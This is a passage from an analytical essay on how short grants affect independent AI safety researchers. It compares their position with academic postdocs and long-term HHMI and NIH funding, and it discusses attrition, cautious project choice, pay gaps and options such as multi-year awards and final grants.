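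Tham and colleagues found no such effect in labs with several grants, presumably because the head of the lab could pay people from another grant until the renewal arrived. This makes it more likely that the missing money caused the departures. But a difference-in-differences comparison can't fully rule out that a lab's renewal was late because its recent work had gone badly, and that staff left for the same reason.

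An independent researcher with one grant is in much the same position as a lab with one R01. In some ways the researcher is worse off, because a professor whose grant lapses usually still has a university salary, while the independent researcher may have no income. The gaps can also be much longer than 30 days, since Lightcone Commons can take five months to answer.

The exact figure of 40 per cent does not apply to independent AI safety researchers. Some of the lab workers may have needed a job to keep their visas, which people working in their own country do not. Many independent researchers expect gaps and save for them, while a technician on a university payroll has less reason to. AI safety researchers can also often find well-paid technical work, so they may leave sooner but suffer less when they do.

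The biomedical data are from 2005 to 2018, and American scientists have since found it harder to replace lost funding. ITIF, a Washington think tank, reports in *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025) that NIH made 1,319 (24 per cent) fewer R01 awards in 2025.

Most of the evidence on departures from AI safety comes from personal accounts. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Richard Möhn (2020) described four years of trying to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima, in southern Japan. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and supported himself for much of that time with part-time work. Paul Christiano, an established alignment researcher, then funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had decided he needed $5,000 a month, which had to cover social insurance and savings for periods without work.

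When Christiano's money ended, Möhn applied to the LTFF and to a fund run by the EA Foundation, but both rejected him. AI Safety Camp had already accepted him for its 2020 programme in Toronto and chosen his research proposal for one of its teams. He had started contributing, but could not find funding for March to May, when the camp took place. In March he announced that he was leaving the field.

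Möhn did not blame the funders. He thought his results were not obviously good enough for Christiano to continue, and he had not built relationships with people who could vouch for him. He knew less about mathematics and machine learning than most young researchers in the field. He had also dawdled, and only got this under control around the time the money ran out. Moving closer to other researchers would have helped, but he did not want to for family reasons.

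He could have gone back to part-time work and filled the gaps in his knowledge, but he no longer wanted to. He stopped full-time research and lost the project at the camp because he didn't have the money. Lack of money was not the only reason he left the field, and a longer grant might just have delayed his decision.

His account also describes forgetting, which employment records would not show. During the funded period he studied the basics of machine learning for the third time, and when he left he worried about forgetting them again. When one person leaves a laboratory, colleagues still know how its experiments work, but a lone researcher who stops for six months may have to rely entirely on memory and notes to resume the project.

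The 63 scholars in the winter 2023–24 MATS fellowship also reported that funding was a bigger obstacle to a career in alignment at the end of the program than at the start. They reported fewer obstacles overall, with less trouble finding mentors and collaborators and writing grant proposals.

This is unsurprising because at the start the scholars had a stipend for the next few months, and at the end it was about to stop, even for those who hoped to join the spring extension. The survey therefore measures how worried scholars were about money, not how many had to drop their projects.

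The other main obstacle was publication record, which more than 60 per cent of scholars said was holding them back at the end of the programme. Mentors thought that 77 per cent of the 56 scholars they evaluated could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within the next year. They may have overrated their own scholars, but even if they were right, many scholars needed another award to finish a paper that would have strengthened their application for it.

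### Do short horizons lead to safer projects?

Short grants may narrow research by discouraging ambitious projects. Suppose a safe project has an 80 per cent chance of producing a presentable result within three months and a 90 per cent chance within nine. An ambitious project has a 20 per cent chance within three months and a 60 per cent chance within nine. The researcher applies for renewal three months before the money ends, and gets it only if there is a result to show. Choosing the ambitious project then lowers the chance of renewal by 60 percentage points on a six-month grant and by 30 on a twelve-month grant. A funder can reduce this penalty without lengthening the grant by giving credit for a good attempt.

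Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for this kind of effect among leading life scientists. They compared 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation, with 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied on other grants, especially from NIH. HHMI and NIH awards differ in more than length, and small AI safety grants differ from both.

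| | NIH R01 grant | HHMI appointment | Short-term grant in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | Typically three to five years | Five years for most, three or seven for some | Usually six to twelve months |
| First renewal | As strict as later ones | Lenient | At the LTFF, required strong progress |
| After a rejection | Funding ends | Two further years of funding while the lab winds down | Funding ends |
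| What the funder chooses | A project with set deliverables | A person, who can change direction | A person's proposal |
| Feedback | Varies widely in depth and quality | Detailed advice from leading scientists | Nobody has to provide it |

After their appointment, HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than comparable prize winners and about 97 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also failed more often, publishing about 35 per cent more papers that ranked lower for citations than any of their earlier work. Their subjects also changed more, judging by the keywords on their papers.

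HHMI's scientists were already ahead before their appointments, with an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1 per cent, against 3.7 for the prize winners. To adjust for this, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners with similar records, compared how each scientist's output changed over time, and left out 49 people who had no good match in the other group. Simply picking rising stars would not be expected to produce the HHMI group's extra failures, but a committee good at spotting people about to take risks could, and the researchers could not rule this out.

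They also could not say how much of the difference came from the length of the awards. HHMI scientists had generous budgets, expert feedback and labs of 10 to 25 people, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists funded by NIH. An independent researcher whose grant grows from six months to five years would get only the longer funding.

For three years after the appointments, the two groups published at about the same rate. HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder of short grants who checked after six months, or even two years, would have seen no benefit from giving people more freedom.

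HHMI's first review was lenient in practice as well as in policy. How much a scientist had published had no detectable effect on the first reappointment but did affect the second. The LTFF, by contrast, took risks on newcomers but was stricter about renewals, so a researcher who hoped for a second grant had a reason to choose projects that were likely to succeed during the first.

Azoulay and colleagues begin with Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah. In 1980 he asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH funded the application anyway, and Capecchi put almost all his effort into the project the reviewers disliked. Within four years he had strong evidence that it could work. NIH renewed the grant, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize. He later wrote that his NIH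 funding would have ended abruptly if he had not got the data in time. On six-month grants, he would have needed seven renewals to cover those four years. His case is weak evidence of how often such gambles succeed, because scientists whose gambles failed rarely get to tell their stories.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its size. They surveyed professors at about 150 American research institutions and used 4,175 responses. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of random size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years), then picked from a list of five the two most important changes it would allow. The list included riskier projects, faster work and new directions.

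Longer grants made professors less interested in speed. The estimates imply that doubling a grant's length lowers the share who would choose to work faster by about four percentage points, from an average of 36 per cent. Longer grants made professors with tenure (a permanent post) more willing to take risks, but not professors as a whole. The effect of doubling a grant's length on risk-taking was about seven points larger for tenured professors than for the others.

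This result counts against the idea that a somewhat longer grant is enough to make independent researchers take more risks. They have even less job security than professors without tenure. If they have to find a job or another grant in a year, an extra six months may only give them more time to finish the same safe project. Myers and Tham suggest a similar explanation for professors without tenure, who may care more about their performance reviews than about when a particular grant ends.

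Realistic changes to a grant, making it 15 to 30 per cent longer or larger, changed the share choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. But the shortest grant in the experiment lasted two years, twice as long as many independent researchers get. Extending a grant from six months to a year could have a larger effect, because it would allow some experiments that can't be done in six months.

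The answers are also predictions about hypothetical money, and only 3.3 per cent of those invited completed the survey. Myers and Tham found that respondents and non-respondents had similar grants and publications. They also randomly varied the reminders and rewards so they could adjust for differences they could not observe.

In a second experiment, the professors said how much money they would give up for a longer grant. On average they would trade about $50,000 for an extra year, or between 4 and 7 per cent of the average grant. Myers and Tham described the value of a grant as

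value ∝ A^γ × D^(1−γ),

where A is the amount, D is the duration and γ (gamma) is the weight on money. They estimated γ at about 0.77, so a 1 per cent increase in money was worth more than three times as much as a 1 per cent increase in time.

This formula doesn't suit independent researchers, who generally need twice as much money to work for twice as long. It implies that someone with $50,000 for six months would be equally happy with about $40,500 for a year. That exchange could make sense for the salaried professors in the survey, who earned about $157,000 on average, of which only about $25,000 depended on grants. For someone who lives on the grant, it would cut income from about $8,300 to about $3,400 a month.

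The clearest complaints that insecure work makes research more cautious come from geographers. Science|Business' *Survey of UK researchers finds that precarious employment leads to conservative science* describes a survey of around 350 UK-based academic geographers. One respondent felt pressure to choose "buzz worthy" subjects. Johanne Bruun of the University of Birmingham, who co-wrote the survey report, said that the few available jobs tended to be in climate and the environment, so people moved towards those subjects. She added that people avoided work that might look too radical or political, and that short contracts favoured projects with immediate results.

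The survey measures how geographers believe insecure contracts affect their work. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and the reported results don't compare the projects of temporary and permanent staff. An independent researcher who wants a job at an AI company has a similar incentive to study whatever the company is hiring for, even if they think another question matters more.

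Narrow research in AI safety can also have other causes. At MATS in winter 2023–24, 52 per cent of the scholars' presentations were about interpretability, and MATS planned to make the topic less dominant in its research. Scholars work in their mentor's area, so this proportion depends heavily on which mentors MATS chose, and longer stipends for the same scholars would not have changed it much. Isolating the effect of short grants would require comparing the topics of similar researchers with different amounts of funding time left.

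### How much research time do applications take?

Applications are a considerable burden for professors. Those surveyed by Myers and Tham worked about 50 hours a week and spent 39 per cent of that time on research and 9 per cent, or about four and a half hours, looking for money. In an earlier survey by Myers, fundraising took about 15 per cent of their time. One geographer in the UK survey said that applications had taken weeks of writing and thinking time.

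Grant applications are usually a smaller problem for independent AI safety researchers than for professors. John Wentworth needed about a day for each LTFF application. At that rate, ten applications would take about 4 per cent of a working year. An independent researcher can describe one person's work, while professors often have to request funding for a whole lab. A lone researcher has no staff to continue the project while they apply, but losing a day or two is bearable.

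Trying to look like someone worth funding can take far longer. From April to December 2017, for example, Möhn worked part time and began writing software that he hoped would persuade the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on existential risks, to hire him. The next year he applied to Ought, a research organisation, and improved one of its programs even though it did not take him on. He learned from both projects and got some useful research practice, but he moved between areas and had to start from scratch each time. He later thought he should have stayed in one area, so that each project could build on the one before, and kept up relationships with the researchers in it.

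Much of this would not count as application time in a survey, because Möhn was nominally doing projects. His work was also scattered partly by choice, because he tried to pursue whatever seemed most relevant to alignment instead of his existing interest in programming languages. Someone with a secure income can make the same mistake, but a researcher who has to impress a new employer or funder every few months has an extra reason to keep changing direction.

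Renewals can be less demanding than this. HHMI asked scientists for their five most notable papers from the previous five years and a short plan for the next five years. Its review took six weeks, while NIH's took at least three months. HHMI could work this way partly because it already knew the scientists, and a funder considering someone's third or fourth grant would also know the applicant.

### When a deadline helps

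A short grant can also help a researcher by ending unproductive work. Someone who has spent a year on an idea may be reluctant to admit that it has failed, but to renew the grant they have to explain to someone else what they have learned.

Möhn's case gives this argument some support. He said he always doubted whether his research was useful, whereas with software he knew when it worked. After the rejections he decided to look for a job in software, which he expected to enjoy more. Another two years of funding might have made him a better researcher, since he had only just got his dawdling under control, or it might have kept him in work that did not suit him. It isn't clear from his account which would have happened. He did not regret the attempt, because he had learned a good deal and met people he could work with later.

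Short grants can also lead to sustained work. Wentworth was still living on LTFF money more than three years after his first grant. But people who keep winning grants are easier to find than people who stopped, and few who stop write about it as openly as Möhn did.

A deadline is more useful when people can tell by then whether a project is working. If an experiment on a language model should show an effect within a month, a researcher with nothing after six months probably ought to try something else. Theory is harder to judge at the same fixed six-month deadline, because failed proofs might mean that the idea is wrong or that the researcher has ruled out the easy approaches.

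Manso's theory, which underlies the study by Azoulay and colleagues, is that a funder who wants people to explore should promise not to drop them after poor early results, even when dropping them would look sensible at the time. Researchers choose projects before anyone knows how the work will turn out, so if they expect to lose funding at the first disappointment, they will avoid projects that are likely to disappoint at first. A funder who keeps the promise will pay for some projects that fail.

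HHMI accepted that cost but did not fund everyone indefinitely. It ended 15.5 per cent of appointments at the first review and 28.3 per cent of the remainder at the second. At those rates, about 61 in every 100 scientists would pass both reviews. Those who did not pass had two more years of funding, so they could look for other money without closing their labs. An independent researcher whose renewal fails has only the rest of the current grant and any savings.

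## How closely does this resemble an academic postdoc?

Postdocs also rely on temporary funding and hope for a permanent job. But they have doctorates, usually have an employer, and mostly work for a professor who applies for the funding. Many independent AI safety researchers have none of these.

The NIH and the US National Science Foundation define a postdoc as someone with a doctorate who spends a limited period in mentored, advanced training. Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025) use this definition in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, but add that many postdocs have become fairly low-paid laboratory staff who depend on a professor for support. The professor supervises them and usually has to win another grant to keep them on. The postdocs most like grantees are those who win their own fellowships, some of whom are not university employees.

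American universities had 18,101 postdocs in 1979, 68,500 at the peak in 2019 and 65,850 in 2023. Waiting for a job was already common before most of this growth. In 1969 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, described the postdoc as a mostly enjoyable apprenticeship. By 1981 it reported that 16 per cent of postdocs had taken the position because they could find no other work. Almost 40 per cent of people who earned chemistry or physics doctorates in 1972 had extended a postdoc for lack of jobs.

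### How temporary are university contracts?

The most detailed figures on contracts come from Britain. Vitae's *Do researchers' early careers have to be precarious?* (2019) cites surveys in which 72 per cent of university research staff said they were on fixed-term contracts, down from 82 per cent in 2009. The figure was 86 per cent among those who had finished their doctorate in the previous five years.

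The latest figure is 64 per cent for 2024–25, from Sahin (2026), in *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce*. Most of the apparent improvement since the Vitae surveys comes from a change of source. Sahin used data that universities report to the Higher Education Statistics Agency, and those data already showed a share of 67 per cent between 2014–15 and 2017–18. The share was 65 per cent in 2022–23, according to Times Higher Education's *Give researchers two-year minimum contracts, UCU manifesto urges* (2025), which also reports that about 90 per cent of German scientists are on temporary contracts.

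British law generally entitles staff to an open-ended contract after four years of fixed-term employment, but that contract can still end when the grant does, so it may be no more secure than a fixed-term one. The University of Bristol normally gives researchers an open-ended contract if it expects at least twelve months of funding, while Imperial College London tends to use fixed-term contracts until the four-year rule applies. Newman, Gulliver and Leggett (2022), in *Quantifying and describing the experiences of long-term researchers (LTRs) at Imperial*, found that 79 per cent of Imperial's 1,720 research staff had fixed-term contracts.

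A six-month award is ordinary for an independent AI safety researcher but would be unusual at a British university. Vitae analysed a 2016 survey that included 300 people working in university research three and a half years after their doctorate. Three-quarters had a fixed-term contract of at least twelve months, and 6 per cent had a shorter one. At Cambridge, 13 per cent of research staff were on contracts of twelve months or less, according to a union study reported by Times Higher Education.

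Many people nevertheless stay on temporary contracts for years. Newman and colleagues counted 370 researchers (22 per cent) who had been at Imperial for at least five years, 207 who had been there for at least eight and 73 for at least fourteen. Some had already worked elsewhere, so these figures may understate their total time as postdocs. But a count of current staff over-represents people who stay a long time, so these figures don't show that 22 per cent of new postdocs will stay for five years.

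Universities can sometimes pay a researcher between grants. In the Imperial survey, about a third of researchers with less than five years' experience and 59 per cent of those with fourteen years or more had received such bridge funding. Independent researchers must rely on savings unless they can find a funder to cover the gap.

### How many postdocs become professors?

Andalib, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson (2018), in *The Postdoc Queue*, treat postdocs as people waiting in line for a tenure-track job, the kind of post that can lead to a permanent professorship. They leave the queue either by getting such a job or by giving up and doing something else. The model needs four quantities:

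- λ (lambda), the number of people who start a postdoc each year
- μ (mu), the number who move from a postdoc to a tenure-track job each year
- L, the number of postdocs at any one time
- γ (gamma), the share of postdocs who leave for other work each year

If the number of postdocs is steady, as many people must leave as arrive:

λ = μ + Lγ

The chance of getting a tenure-track job is then μ/λ, and the average time in the queue is L/λ. Using a national survey of people with American doctorates from 2008 to 2013, Andalib and colleagues estimated the chance at 17 per cent and the average time at 2.9 years. If 100 people started each year, there would be about 290 postdocs at any one time. Each year, 17 would move to tenure-track jobs and 83 would go elsewhere.

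The model is based on the assumption that the great majority of postdocs want a tenure-track job when they start. If only 70 per cent do, and nobody else takes one, the chance for those who want it rises to 24 per cent. The estimate also counts only people who moved directly from a postdoc to the tenure track, so it may miss those who took another job first. Kahn and Ginther (2017), in *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine*, found that 27.4 per cent of former biomedical postdocs held tenured or tenure-track research jobs about ten years after their doctorate, but only 21 per cent of those who earned their doctorates in 2001–2003 did.

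Estimates of how long a postdoc lasts also vary. Andalib and colleagues estimated 3.6 years for biomedical scientists, while Kahn and Ginther found an average of 4.5 years within the first eight years after the doctorate. Andalib and colleagues inferred total time from a survey of current postdocs, using time since graduation as a stand-in for time in the job. Kahn and Ginther followed careers over time, which is more direct, but their sample included doctorates from as early as 1980. Both sets of data are now old, but *PhDs in queue and the US science workforce trajectory*, a simulation tested against data up to 2023, still describes a long queue of people in temporary and lower-paid positions.

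Andalib and colleagues' curves suggest that someone who has been a postdoc for several years can expect to remain one for about as many more years as a new postdoc. This pattern describes postdocs as a whole, and someone with a strong record might still have much better prospects than average.

Nobody could yet run the same calculation for AI safety with much confidence. If 200 people were doing independent research at any one time and 100 started every year, the average stay would be two years. But there is no reliable count of either group, and the field is growing too quickly to assume that the number of researchers is steady. Independent researchers are also not all waiting for the same kind of job.

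### What a postdoc costs in later earnings

Kahn and Ginther used national survey data on 10,402 people who earned American biomedical doctorates between 1980 and 2010. In the first four years, those who started in a postdoc had a median salary of $44,724 in 2013 dollars, compared with $73,662 for those who went straight into other work. Ten years after the doctorate, former postdocs still earned $12,002 a year less on average, after adjusting for measures of ability, background and field.

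The gap narrowed with time, but over fifteen years, people who ended up in industry after starting in a postdoc still earned 21 per cent less in total than those who had not done one, a loss of almost $240,000. The loss was 17 per cent both in government and nonprofit jobs and in university research off the tenure track.

Differences in ability are an unlikely explanation, because the available measures suggest that postdocs were stronger academically than people who skipped the postdoc. Kahn and Ginther also considered whether postdocs were better at research but worse at other work. If so, postdocs should have earned more in university research off the tenure track, but they earned less there too. The study still can't rule out other differences, such as people who choose a postdoc caring more about the subject of their research and accepting less money for it throughout their careers.

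Some of the later gap probably reflects lost industry experience. Ten years after the doctorate, someone who spent four years as a postdoc has had at most six years to advance in an industry job. For AI safety grantees, the size of any similar gap would depend partly on the work they did during the grant. A researcher who trains and tests language models may gain more skills that companies pay for than one who works on theory.

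### Postdocs and grantees point by point

The table compares a typical postdoc with a researcher who works alone on a short-term grant. Fellows on a MATS extension fall somewhere in between.

| | Academic postdoc | Independent grantee | Effect on the grantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of award | Usually at least a year in the UK | Usually six to twelve months | Worse |
| Pay | About $54,000 to $74,000 on the NIH scale | $100,000 a year at the LTFF's rate, equivalent to a salary of about $77,000 | Slightly better until there is a gap |
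| Benefits and tax | Employer usually pays part of the cost | Researcher pays | Worse |
| Supervision | A professor, who usually also sets the project | Nobody from day to day | Freer but more isolated |
| Visa | University can often sponsor one | A grant alone usually isn't enough | Worse for people who need one |
| Recognised credential | Close to essential for a biomedical professorship | Known mainly within AI safety | Worse in academia |
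| Job at the end | About one in five reach the tenure track | No reliable figure | Unclear |
| Outside options | Vary by field | Often well-paid technical work | Better for people with those skills |

The NIH pay range comes from *Examining the associations between mental health, life balance, work-method autonomy*, a study of postdocs published in December 2024. In Britain, Sahin found that nearly 80 per cent of full-time research-only staff earned less than £52,183 in 2024–25, but that group also includes people more senior than postdocs.

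A grantee's small advantage in pay disappears quickly if there are gaps between grants. At the LTFF's rate, a three-month gap after every twelve-month grant would reduce average income to the equivalent of a salary of about $62,000. The same gap after every six-month grant would reduce it to about $51,000, which is below the bottom of the NIH range.

Both groups earn much less than they could elsewhere. In Kahn and Ginther's data, starting postdocs earned about 61 per cent as much as people who went straight into other jobs. The LTFF aimed for about 70 per cent of industry pay, but if it added nothing for the costs an employer would cover, grantees were left with about 54 per cent after paying them. In that case, a researcher who could earn $200,000 in industry would give up about $92,000 a year, compared with about $29,000 for the starting postdocs in the study.

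Employment also matters when someone falls ill, has a child or reaches the end of a contract. An employee can at least ask an institution for help and rely on employment rights, whereas the LTFF's role ended with the grant. Not every postdoc receives generous support, though. Research Professional News reported a union finding that 30 per cent of British universities could not say whether they moved research staff to other jobs when their contracts ended.

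Visas prevent some people from following a career path that works for others. Universities often sponsor researchers from abroad, but a funder that pays an individual a stipend is not their employer. A citizen can usually take the grant and start work, while someone from abroad may first need a host organisation or a visa that does not depend on a job. Postdocs can have visa problems too. Several long-term researchers at Imperial said visas were a problem that Brexit had made worse.

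It is harder to say which arrangement is better for supervision. Postdocs can lose years to a bad supervisor, and in interviews at the University of Edinburgh, researchers named their line manager more often than anything else as a source of good or bad luck. Independent researchers avoid this risk, but they also have nobody nearby to notice mistakes, make introductions or write a reference based on daily work. They may need those references more than postdocs do, because AI safety employers rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they know.

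Over time, a postdoc can also gain management experience that a lone researcher cannot. At Imperial, 76 per cent of researchers with eight to ten years' experience supervised students, 63 per cent supervised junior colleagues and half taught. Universities often gave them little formal credit for this, but it is close to what AI safety organisations say they need most, which is senior researchers who can manage others. Someone who has spent the same years working alone may know more about their subject but be less suited to those jobs.

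The grantee has more control over the research than a postdoc does. Many funders require the leader of a university grant to have a permanent post, so postdocs can do much of the thinking behind an application without being allowed to lead it. An independent researcher applies in their own name and can work on a question that no professor wants to fund. Funders still influence the choice of question, but mainly when they decide on the application.

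Grantees can also find out sooner whether they are suited to research. A MATS fellowship, an extension and one twelve-month grant together take about 21 to 27 months. A biomedical scientist in Kahn and Ginther's study would typically have spent 11 to 13 years in graduate school and postdocs before looking for a permanent position. Someone who enters MATS without a doctorate and leaves the field two years later has lost much less time. But they also leave without a doctorate, which will matter if they later want to work in a university.

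For researchers without a doctorate, the postdoc can be the wrong comparison. Their experience may be closer to that of a first-year PhD student, who usually has a supervisor and several years to learn. They are called independent because of how they are funded, which is little indication of whether they are ready to work alone.

### Candidates, accidental stayers and career researchers

The Edinburgh interviews come from Menard and Shinton (2022), *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts*. Menard, who was a long-term researcher herself, interviewed 24 people between April and June 2021. All had spent at least eight years on temporary research contracts since their highest degree. The participants were volunteers still working in research, so the study can't show why others left or how common each career path is.

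Menard and Shinton describe three groups of researchers: candidates, who want a permanent academic post; accidental long-term researchers, who did not or could not plan their careers; and career researchers, who choose to keep doing research despite the insecurity. Most participants had moved from one group to another.

Twelve of the study's participants had sought academic posts at some point. All twelve had applied for independent fellowships, and five had won one. Most had also sought teaching and management experience, because universities expect it of permanent staff. By the time of the study, three had obtained academic posts, and some of the others had been trying for up to seventeen years.

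Many AI safety grantees look like candidates, including the MATS extension scholars who hoped for jobs at safety organisations and the people the LTFF funded partly because they had not yet found a job. But a university candidate knows roughly what selection committees want, even if it is hard to get. AI safety employers vary more in what they want, and someone can publish good independent work without meeting anyone who could hire them.

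Accidental researchers had reached their positions in several ways. Some had stayed with a successful research group, where each new project brought another contract. Some worked across disciplines and did not fit the posts universities advertised. Seven, all women, worked part time and felt that colleagues' attitudes to part-time work had held back their careers. Two participants had no doctorate. They did similar work to their colleagues at similar grades, but were not eligible for fellowships or lectureships and had often taken whatever job would pay.

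A MATS fellow could become a long-term researcher by accident in much the same way. The project is unfinished after twelve weeks, so the fellow takes an extension, and then a grant because the next result seems close. Each decision can be sensible even if the fellow never chose a career funded by short awards. But continuing is harder for the former fellow, who has to win each grant alone, than for someone in a university group whose professor has a record of winning them.

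Eleven participants were career researchers. About half had spent more than twenty years on temporary contracts. Some knew an instrument or model so well that their group could hardly replace them, and others had skills and contacts that helped them move between projects. Seven had never applied for a fellowship or lectureship. Several thought a lectureship would bring more stress and less time for research.

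John Wentworth, still on LTFF money years after his first grant, is the clearest example of a possible career researcher in AI safety. He seems to have planned for independent research from the beginning, whereas none of the Edinburgh participants had started as career researchers, because universities offered almost no such career. Eight of them had become career researchers after starting as accidental ones, two had left academic posts and one had been a candidate.

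These types describe grantees' aims better than their likely future. Short awards in AI safety are too recent for many people to have spent eight years on them. Small surveys and individual cases suggest that candidates and accidental stayers are more common than committed career researchers, but nobody has surveyed a representative sample.

### How insecurity affects wellbeing

At Imperial, researchers with eight to ten years' experience seemed to have the hardest time. Sixty-three per cent had less than a year left on their contracts. They were the group most likely to be looking for another job and least likely to feel secure in the long term. They also felt less valued by their managers, their teams and the university than researchers at any other stage.

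People with eleven or more years of experience felt somewhat safer in the short term. This could mean that experience brings some security, or that the people who coped worst had already left. Across all stages, researchers rated how much their manager and team valued them at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.5 for their department and 3.7 for Imperial. A postdoc can therefore feel like a full member of a research group but dispensable to the institution that employs them.

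In the Edinburgh interviews, candidates were the most dissatisfied. One was "bored" and "sick of it" and said they would probably leave if something good came up. Some career researchers had stopped worrying about their next contract because they had always found one, and one researcher said the work-life balance was quite good. In a 2016 survey that Vitae cites, people most often left university research because they wanted better long-term prospects, wanted more security or would no longer accept short contracts.

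For AI safety grantees, there is only scattered evidence to compare with this, such as the MATS extension scholars' worries about funding, the LTFF manager's view that even a twelve-month grant is rough, and the Oxford researcher's struggle to write. These accounts aren't enough to show whether grantees are more or less happy than postdocs. MATS scholars and Imperial researchers who were worried about their careers also had more reason to answer a survey on the subject.

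The Edinburgh interviews suggest that insecurity is hardest on people who want a different job and can't get it. A grantee who could move to a well-paid company job next month may find a six-month award tolerable, even exciting. Someone with no savings, no doctorate and a visa about to expire may worry constantly on the same award.

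## What has been tried to give researchers longer or steadier support?

A few researchers have had awards lasting two years or more. Other schemes offer independent researchers somewhere to work, a well-paid fellowship or more time to find their next job, but most last a year or less. Their reported results don't compare participants with similar people on ordinary short grants.

### Multi-year awards

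The LTFF gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years, after giving her a similar amount in late 2020. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, paid the other half, so she could count on about $100,000 a year. Kosoy applies the mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grant, found her work hard to judge, as he had read little of her main research and could find nobody to explain it simply. According to Bergal and colleagues, he relied mainly on good references and on her contributions to online discussions.

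Funders make short grants partly to see results before committing more money. But a manager who can't understand the results learns little from checking them every six months, and may do better to consult experts once and leave the researcher alone for two years. Splitting the cost of Kosoy's support between two funders also limited each one's commitment to about $50,000 a year, and she would have kept half her income if one had withdrawn. Her research led to several public blog posts, but there is no way to tell whether she would have produced less on two one-year grants.

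The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has offered postdoctoral fellowships. These are for people with doctorates, which many independent researchers don't have.

### Host organisations

Meridian, which runs an AI safety research community in Cambridge, England, invites researchers to stay for three to twelve months. Its *Visiting Researcher*, an advertisement for the spring 2026 cohort, offers a workspace, regular meetings with a research manager, help with publication and chances to present work, but does not mention a stipend. In 2025 Meridian's organisers hoped to work towards stable, funded positions, but the 2026 scheme directs researchers to outside funders instead. *AI Safety Research Accelerator* describes a workshop where researchers refine their proposals and hear what funders want. Meridian then acts as their fiscal sponsor and considers them for a residency with visa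 support.

This could help someone who is isolated, needs a visa or can't easily receive charitable money as an individual, but it doesn't make the grant longer. Meridian claims in its advertisement that visitors get more done there in a few months than in a year of working independently, and quotes two satisfied researchers from the autumn 2025 cohort. Meridian chose those quotes to attract applicants, so they are weak evidence of what a typical visitor gains.

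PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, has paid and supported its affiliates. In its call for affiliates, PIBBSS promised a "serious long-term home", but the first term was normally six months, after which it would consider an extension to twelve. *Affiliate Program* lists a stipend of $6,000 to $10,000 a month for full-time work and says the program is not actively enrolling new people.

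PIBBSS also had to raise money for short periods. It asked donors on Manifund to fund at least six affiliates for six months, which would cost $216,000 to $360,000 in stipends alone. A host that raises money six months at a time can't safely promise anyone two years of support. PIBBSS says that some of its alumni have founded organisations or found safety jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are selected successes and don't show what share of alumni did so.

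Some training programmes also keep their best fellows on, which lets them continue working with the same colleagues. MATS funds extensions, and ERA offers top fellows funded full-time positions of at least six months after its ten-week programme in Cambridge (*About the Fellowship*).

### Anthropic's fellowship

Anthropic's fellowship has become shorter and better paid. At launch it offered six months at $2,100 a week, or about $55,000 in total. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it offered four months at $3,850 a week, or about $67,000, with a possible extension. Fellows also get around $15,000 a month for computing, nearly twice what the LTFF estimated a researcher needed to live on. Someone working alone would struggle to afford similar experiments.

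More than 200 people have taken part in the fellowship since early 2025. Over 65 per cent have published work from it, and over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full time at Anthropic. For those fellows, a short award led to a salaried job, though Anthropic picks people it thinks are promising and might have hired some of them anyway. Anthropic says many others went on to safety work elsewhere but doesn't give a number.

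The fellowship is less helpful to someone who wants to stay independent. Anthropic's researchers propose the projects, which have to fit the company's priorities, and the company then hires many of the strongest fellows. The LTFF managers want more technical researchers outside the AI companies, and this does little to provide them.

### Final grants and early notice

A funder can also make it easier for a researcher to leave. The medical research funder HHMI pays its scientists for two more years after declining to renew their funding, but the effect of that final funding on its own is unknown. Even three months' pay after a rejection would give an independent researcher time to write up the work and look for a job.

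Final grants could save money if they stopped researchers from job-hunting during their current grants. In the earlier example of ten newcomers, four of whom the funder keeps for three years, giving all ten a three-month final grant when their funding ends would cost an extra $250,000. With one-year grants, each year of good research costs $200,000 if researchers spend the last three months of every grant looking for work. If the promise of a final grant keeps them working until they hear the decision, the cost falls to about $171,000, including the final grants. With six-month grants, it falls from $250,000 to about $146,000.

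This only works if researchers trust the promise, so the funder should set the money aside when it makes the first grant. Early notice costs less but works poorly for short grants. To give three months' notice, the funder would have to judge a six-month grant on three months of work, compared with nine months of work for a twelve-month grant.

### Are organisations scarcer than trained people?

The Transformative AI Fund hopes to ease what its founders see as a shortage of organisations to employ the people the field trains. EA Funds attributes the shortage partly to the risk of starting an organisation, which often means passing up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising. The fund expects more people to try if small early grants arrive quickly and reliably. It accepts that most of these grants will achieve little, and relies on an occasional large success to justify the rest.

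An organisation can give researchers a steadier income by spreading the risk of a failed renewal, as biomedical labs with several grants seem to do. Suppose five researchers each have a one-year grant with an 80 per cent chance of renewal. Working alone, each has a 20 per cent chance of losing their whole income at the end of the year. If they work for one organisation, it will lose one grant on average and can pay that researcher from a reserve until the next grant arrives. The chance of losing all five grants is about 0.03 per cent if the renewal decisions are independent, but much higher if every grant depends on the same donor.

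A new organisation doesn't have this protection yet. Even a grant at the top of the fund's usual range would pay one person for only about eighteen months. The founder then has to raise more money while running the project, and anyone they hire may be no more secure than a grantee.

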